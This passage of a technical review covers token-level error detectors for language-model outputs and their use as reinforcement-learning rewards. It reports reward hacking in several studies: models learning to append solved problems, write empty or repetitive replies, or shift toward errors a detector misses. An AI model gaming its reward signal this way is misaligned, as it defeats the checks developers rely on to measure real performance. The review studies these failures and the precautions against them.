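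More computation helps if the detector uses it to examine the steps for longer. Raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its score for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments brought no meaningful improvement.

### Other subjects

Min and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B as a token detector by giving each token the score of the step it belonged to. Its F1 was 34.6 on Math-500, 13.8 on physics, 13.7 on finance and 8.1 on graduate-level science. TokenHD-8B scored 64 to 66 on all four.

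The Math-500 comparison is unfair to the process reward model. If a 50-token step contains a 10-token error, even a perfect step detector marks all 50 tokens, so its precision is 20% and its F1 is 33%. The sharp drop outside mathematics is better evidence of poor transfer, unless errors in those subjects take up a much smaller part of each step.

Training on another kind of reasoning gives only weak results in mathematics. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, training on 20,000 artificial logic examples raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies a process reward model to 14 subjects, including law and chemistry, but trains it on solutions from those same subjects. The training requires only a label for whether each whole solution is correct, because a faulty solution must have at least one wrong step.

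### Where the labels come from

Most answers have no counterpart to the reference transcript in speech recognition, so an expert or another model has to judge each part.

Expert labels are slow to produce. Labeling the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

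Labels from models are cheaper but include the models' mistakes. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check entities by searching the web. It found 80.6% of the errors planted in a set of texts but also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were false, it would mark 161 of them as false along with 126 true ones, so 44% of the entities it marked false would be true. The probes' test labels came from the same process, so a probe that had learned to copy Claude's mistakes would score higher.

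Min and colleagues used different models to label the training and test data, but o3, GPT-5 and the two most influential critics all come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors. Human raters gave the test labels for mathematics and science 4.63 out of 5, but they were checking existing labels with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is easier than finding the errors independently.

Model judgments can still be useful for training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a first-error detector only on a language model's own assessments. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that on ProcessBench, a detector trained on automatically generated step labels had a very low F1, while one trained with large-scale step supervision had the best result.

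Researchers who plant errors in text know where each error is and can label it. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) used this method to create about 156,000 labeled samples of text about images. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in machine translation.

Some failures may not have a single wrong token to label. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest token where a solution went wrong, and counted it only if replacing it led to a correct result. They found such a token in 41% of failures on mathematics problems, but only 17% to 21% on code, instruction-following and agent tasks. These shares are low partly because the models were small and often could not finish correctly even after the replacement, and partly because the study counted only cases where the model clearly preferred the wrong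 token.

### What a detector can do about a missing step

Speech confidence scores cannot flag a word the recognizer left out. Token-level scores for language models have the same limitation. If an answer to x² = 9 gives only x = 3, every token is right, but the solution x = −3 is missing.

TokenHD's training makes this limitation worse. The critics had to copy out the wrong passages, and Min and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers if the critics had marked nothing. The test also excludes these solutions, so it doesn't penalize a detector for missing omissions that the critics left unmarked. Entity probes have a related limit, because a sentence can connect two real people who never met without containing an invented name to flag.

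Step labels can cover an omission by marking the step that needed the missing part. ProcessBench counts a missing condition or justification as an error. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this type of error separately, using correct solutions that GPT-4o had altered. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 60.3 on missing or mistaken prerequisites and averaged 73.9 on false or contradictory statements. People scored 81.6 and 84.3 respectively, so omissions were a much greater problem for the detector.

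In two typical cases from Hard2Verify, Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, accepted proof steps that human experts rejected. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out.

A step detector could score each gap between steps for a missing step, as some speech systems do for missing words, but it would need training examples that mark where each omission occurs. Deleting a necessary step from a correct proof would produce such an example, though a model's own omissions may be harder to spot.

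## What happens when a local signal is used as a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model usually gets one reward for a whole answer, such as 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 + 12 ten times. Seven solutions reach the correct answer, 420, and three miscalculate the product as 418 and end in 430. The average reward is 0.7. Before dividing by the standard deviation, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives every token in a correct solution an advantage of +0.3 and every token in a wrong one −0.7. In a wrong solution, the correct "17 × 24 =" therefore gets the same penalty as "418".

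The credit for "17 × 24 =" cancels out over the whole group, because 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0. The wrong product, "418", gets a total of −2.1, but so does "430", even though adding 12 to 418 does give 430. In solutions of several thousand tokens, the samples soon stop sharing any text, so little of the credit cancels.

Working out which choices deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a single final reward can also encourage wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and that it requires more training samples. Minimum phone error training in speech recognition computed each word's credit exactly from a lattice. Language models have no lattice, so developers have tried rewards from process reward models, probability ratios, stronger "teacher" models and the model's own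 confidence.

### Process reward models

The usual way to turn a process reward model's step scores into credit is to add them up from each step onward:

credit(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects a wrong solution that begins with three planning steps. The wrong steps get negative rewards.

| Step | Process reward | Credit from the sum | Credit weighted toward the worst step |
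|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| Planning 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| Planning 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Solution 1 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Solution 2 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| Solution 3 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| Solution 4 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| Solution 5 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| Solution 6 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The process reward model scored the steps sensibly, but the sum makes planning more likely and solving less likely. A model trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. The last column comes from multiplying each reward by a weight before adding:

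weight(i) = exp(−r(i)/T) / Σ exp(−r(j)/T)

Low rewards get the largest weights. As T approaches 0, only the worst step counts, and the steps after it get no credit or blame. In the table, T is 1, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules. Their process reward model had an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best score previously reported. With summed rewards, training still collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the weighted rule, the average score rose to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final answers alone. Training with process rewards also took only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

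Using process rewards throughout and adding correct final answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3. Nearly all of that lead comes from one contest with 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0 for the combination, 45.4 for process rewards and 45.3 for final answers. The combination also did best with two other starting models, by 2.0 to 3.8 points. It therefore probably helps, but by less than the overall average suggests.

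### Rewards from probability ratios

Step labels are expensive, and a reward can also come from comparing two language models:

r(t) = β × log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))

Here π_ref is the model before some training, π is the same model after it, both probabilities are conditioned on the earlier text, and β is a constant. If training made π more likely to produce good answers, the tokens that became more likely should be the ones that lead to those answers.

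Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this reward for models trained on human preferences between answers. If π is the best possible model for some underlying reward, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref, then

β × log(π / π_ref) = reward for this token + V(after the token) − V(before it)

where V is the total future reward to expect from that point. The ratio therefore measures how much a token changes the outlook, which is close to an advantage. Suppose the probability of "418" falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in training, while "430" after "418" stays at 0.99. With β at 0.05, "418" gets −0.055 and "430" gets zero, so the blame falls on the original mistake.

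A real model only approximates this ideal. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains π on complete answers labeled right or wrong, by making the sum of the token rewards predict the label. It reports that adding step labels brought no further gain. But labels on complete answers constrain only the sum, which training can spread over the tokens in many ways. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes the same mismatch, in which training fits the scores of complete answers but the program then uses the scores of unfinished ones. In conversations, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) found high rewards moving arbitrarily among words such as "with" and "please". Summing the rewards over each turn identified the decisive turn after only 20 updates.

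Cui and colleagues combined these token rewards with final-answer rewards in a method called PRIME. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 with final-answer rewards alone. PRIME also keeps training the reward model on the latest answers and their correctness, which they consider essential to its success. This takes little extra work because the program has already checked the final answers.

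### A teacher's probabilities

In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes an answer and a "teacher", usually a stronger model, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward, as *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) gives it, is

r(t) = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

Suppose the student gives "408" a probability of 0.7 and "418" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. If the student writes "408", the reward is log(0.98/0.7), or +0.34. If it writes "418", the reward is log(0.02/0.3), or −2.71. The student's average reward is 0.7 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 2.71, about −0.58. This is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match.

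*Finding the Evidence* (2026) describes a negative reward as a sign that the student is more confident than the teacher, but the student can be more confident without being wrong. If the student starts a sentence with "So", which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05, the reward is −2.30, almost as low as for the wrong product. The teacher can also be confidently wrong, in which case the student learns the mistake.

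Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), most developers use only the token the student sampled, while some use the student's k most probable tokens. Using the top k tokens ignores the rest of the distribution but gives a less noisy estimate at each position than using only the sampled token.

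The student also decides which text the teacher judges. After "418", a good teacher may give "430" a probability of 0.99 as the natural continuation. The reward is then about zero, which is correct for locating the first mistake but doesn't help the student recover from it. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* describes the teacher's guidance as less faithful further along the student's text. For the same reason, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues for checking the teacher's reliability on text that students wrote. Training can also stall, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) attributes some failures to vanishing learning signals.

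### The model's own confidence

Confidence needs neither a teacher nor correct answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for "self-certainty":

self-certainty = −(1/(n × V)) × Σ Σ log(V × p(j))

The sums run over the n positions in the answer and the V tokens in the vocabulary, and p(j) is the probability of token j at that position. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51. The method, INTUITOR, averages the results across positions and gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so it does not solve the credit problem.

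They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared the result with GRPO using correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | INTUITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

INTUITOR achieved most of GRPO's improvement in mathematics and outperformed it in programming, which neither method had trained on. Part of these gains comes from learning to answer in a usable form. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. On programming tasks, the models first learned during training to write fewer invalid answers, then began to reason before writing code.

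### Why confidence cannot teach correctness

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability q. The entropy is

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability q. Rewarding low entropy means maximizing −H, whose slope with respect to q is log(q/(1 − q)). The slope is +0.41 at q = 0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely, but it is −0.41 at q = 0.4, so training drives the right answer's probability toward zero. A reward for correctness has an expected value of q, so its slope is 1 at every value of q.

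With q written as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), ten gradient steps of size 1 on z move q from 0.6 to 0.90, or from 0.4 to 0.10. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so changing the step size can't change the direction.

The same mechanism can still raise average accuracy. If there are 100 such questions, 60 with q at 0.6 and 40 with q at 0.4, the model gets 52% right at first. Once it is certain about every question, it gets 60% right without having learned any new answers, because it now always gives the answer it initially preferred.

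He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result for majority voting, where the reward is 1 for agreeing with the most common of several sampled answers. If the most common answer stays the same and training keeps making it more likely, its probability converges to 1. They also trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and replaced one right answer with a wrong one. The corrections happened where the most confident sample was usually right even though the model's default answer was wrong.

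### Early gains, then collapse

In longer training, He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell, rather than leveling off as the 100-question example predicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using five confidence rewards and many settings. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

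Training failed in different ways depending on what each reward left unmeasured. Multiplying token probabilities favors short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Five tokens with probability 0.9 each have a product of 0.59, while ten have a product of 0.35. Averaging the log probability or entropy favors predictable tokens, and the model filled its answers with repetition. Training with majority voting or self-certainty deteriorated more slowly, but a model can get a perfect majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question.

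Zhao and colleagues report stable training when the current model computes its own self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring instead, the model learned around step 100 to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this, but longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that it delays collapse without removing the cause.

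Training on fewer problems can be safer. Within 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. He and colleagues suggest that with few problems the model memorizes particular answers and its general behavior changes little. In one test, nearly all the majority answers to 32 training problems were wrong, yet scores on two other sets of problems still rose. These results support using confidence rewards to adapt a model briefly to a small set of questions, but not for open-ended training.

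The starting model also matters. *No Free Lunch* (2025) compared three confidence rewards and found that base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, improved considerably, while instruction-tuned models tended to get worse. It links this to the higher entropy of base models. He and colleagues saw a different pattern. An untuned Llama model collapsed by step 40, while a tuned version improved first and collapsed later. In the Qwen family, the untuned model had failed by step 200, while the tuned one stayed accurate throughout. The two studies may have measured different things. A base model has more to gain at the start, for example by learning the answer format, while a tuned model may stay accurate longer because its preferred answers are more often right.

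### Why a good detector can be a bad reward

An error detector carries information about correctness, so the argument about entropy does not apply to it. But its accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy once a model trains against it. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If every answer the detector does not flag earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.2, the probability of each unflagged answer is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling.

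| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1% | 27% |
| Wrong, and the detector flags it | 97% | 18% |
| Wrong, and the detector misses it | 2% | 55% |

The detector catches 98% of the errors before training and 25% afterward, although the detector itself has not changed. The model gives more right answers, but most of its answers are now errors the detector misses, so a drop in flags would make the improvement look much larger than it is.

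The problem can be worse in practice, because training also produces kinds of text that were absent from the detector's training data, and detectors already lose accuracy on answers from unfamiliar models. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem in all their runs that used only process rewards. Even with the rule that emphasizes the worst step, the model eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and gave these openings high scores because it could not detect that no solution would follow. In the run that reached 49.3, this began at step 270, and the reported score comes from the best saved version of the model.

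A check on the final answer also misses some flaws. In a run with doubled process rewards, some long, highly repetitive solutions reached the right answer and got full reward. Training collapsed within five steps of their first appearance. Giving such solutions zero reward hardly helped, because the model found forms of repetition that the repetition measure did not detect.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator to produce false statements that a detector finds hard but not impossible to recognize. When the generator was rewarded only through the detector, it exploited the reward, which put wrong labels into the detector's training data. The method therefore adds conditions that an example must meet to count as a hallucination and a penalty for trivial answers.

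### Hallucination probes as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as rewards with more success. They started from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and the long factual questions that Obeso and colleagues had used for their probes. One probe finds the boundaries of each factual claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the claim is probably false, the model must keep, retract or correct it and write a short response. Two more probes score retractions and corrections, and that score becomes the reward.

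The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 points, 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer, which made the rest more accurate, and 13 came from fixing the flagged claims. The remaining 10 came from improvement in the model's ordinary writing, without monitoring. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The system also chose the best of 32 candidate responses each time, but the reduction was only slightly smaller without this step.

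Several precautions make the reward harder to exploit. The reward probes read the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. If they read the state of the model being trained, that model could learn to raise its reward by changing its internal vectors without improving its text. The reward also multiplies the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and staying on topic, so gibberish gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

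Prasad and colleagues then checked for unwanted changes. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The probes also ranked responses equally well when they were applied to the trained model's own internal state.

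Freezing the scorer cannot be the whole explanation, because the frozen self-certainty scorer failed within about 100 steps. The probes had learned from labels that Gemini made with the help of web search, so their scores depended on factual accuracy and not just on predictability. They also judged a short response to one claim, which gave the model less opportunity for tricks such as appending a solved problem. But training lasted only 360 steps, and Gemini both made the training labels and did the final evaluation. The model may have learned to exploit some of Gemini's mistakes, which this evaluation would count as improvements. Prasad and colleagues consider it plausible that longer training would defeat the precautions.

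Their probes give one reward to each response. A detector like the one by Min and colleagues could instead reward individual tokens, a possibility they mention but did not test.

### Which tokens carry the learning?

Even when every token gets the same advantage, tokens do not contribute equally. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If it writes a token with probability p, the update to that token's raw score is proportional to

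advantage × (1 − p)

In the arithmetic example, "418" and "430" both had an advantage of −0.7. But "418" had a probability of 0.3 and "430" had 0.99, so the factors are 0.7 and 0.01, and the update is 70 times as large for "418", the actual mistake. Nearly certain tokens usually contribute very little.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trains models on final answers but updates them only at the 20% of tokens where the probabilities had the highest entropy. Across six benchmarks, ignoring the other 80% did not reduce reasoning performance and sometimes improved it. The trained models also wrote longer answers. Training only on the low-entropy 80% sharply reduced the models' overall entropy, leaving them fewer alternatives to explore.

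High entropy marks a place where the solution could go several ways, such as the choice of a method or the word that opens a new line of thought. The entropy calculation doesn't use the token the program then draws, so a good choice and a bad one at the same place have the same entropy. In the soccer puzzle from Wen and colleagues, "At", "After" and "Now" were all good ways to begin the conclusion. A mistake with a probability of 0.95, however, has low entropy and would probably be left out of the selected 20%.

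The method works because it uses entropy only to choose where to update, and uses the correctness of the final answer to set the direction. A penalty on entropy would discourage the open choices themselves. He et al. cite this as one proposed reason that confidence rewards eventually damage reasoning, because such rewards suppress the uncertain transitional words at which a solution can change course.

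### When local rewards add nothing

Final-answer rewards already contain some local information. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that standard GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward that gives each stretch of text the average final reward of the sampled answers that share it. In the arithmetic example, all ten solutions share "17 × 24 =", so its reward is the group average, 0.7, and its advantage is zero. "418" appears only in the three failures, so its reward is 0 and its advantage is −0.7. Adding a separate reward model that estimated the same averages from the same samples would not change the training.

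This built-in credit becomes coarse once the samples diverge, because each answer then has its own text and every token in that text gets the same value. A local reward can then add information only if it comes from another source, such as more samples, step labels or a stronger model.

A local signal can add the most when every sampled answer is wrong, because the advantages computed from the final answers are then all zero. A process reward model can still score a solution that goes wrong at the ninth step higher than one that goes wrong at the first, and a teacher model can still supply a signal at each token. Confidence also supplies a signal, but in this case it can only reinforce wrong answers.

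When final answers are easy to check and some samples succeed, local rewards mainly speed up training. PRIME reached the same training reward as final-answer training with 2.5 times fewer samples, and Cheng and colleagues found a similar gain with process rewards. Both methods did best when training included at least some correct final answers. Cheng and colleagues also note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and instead checked the final result.
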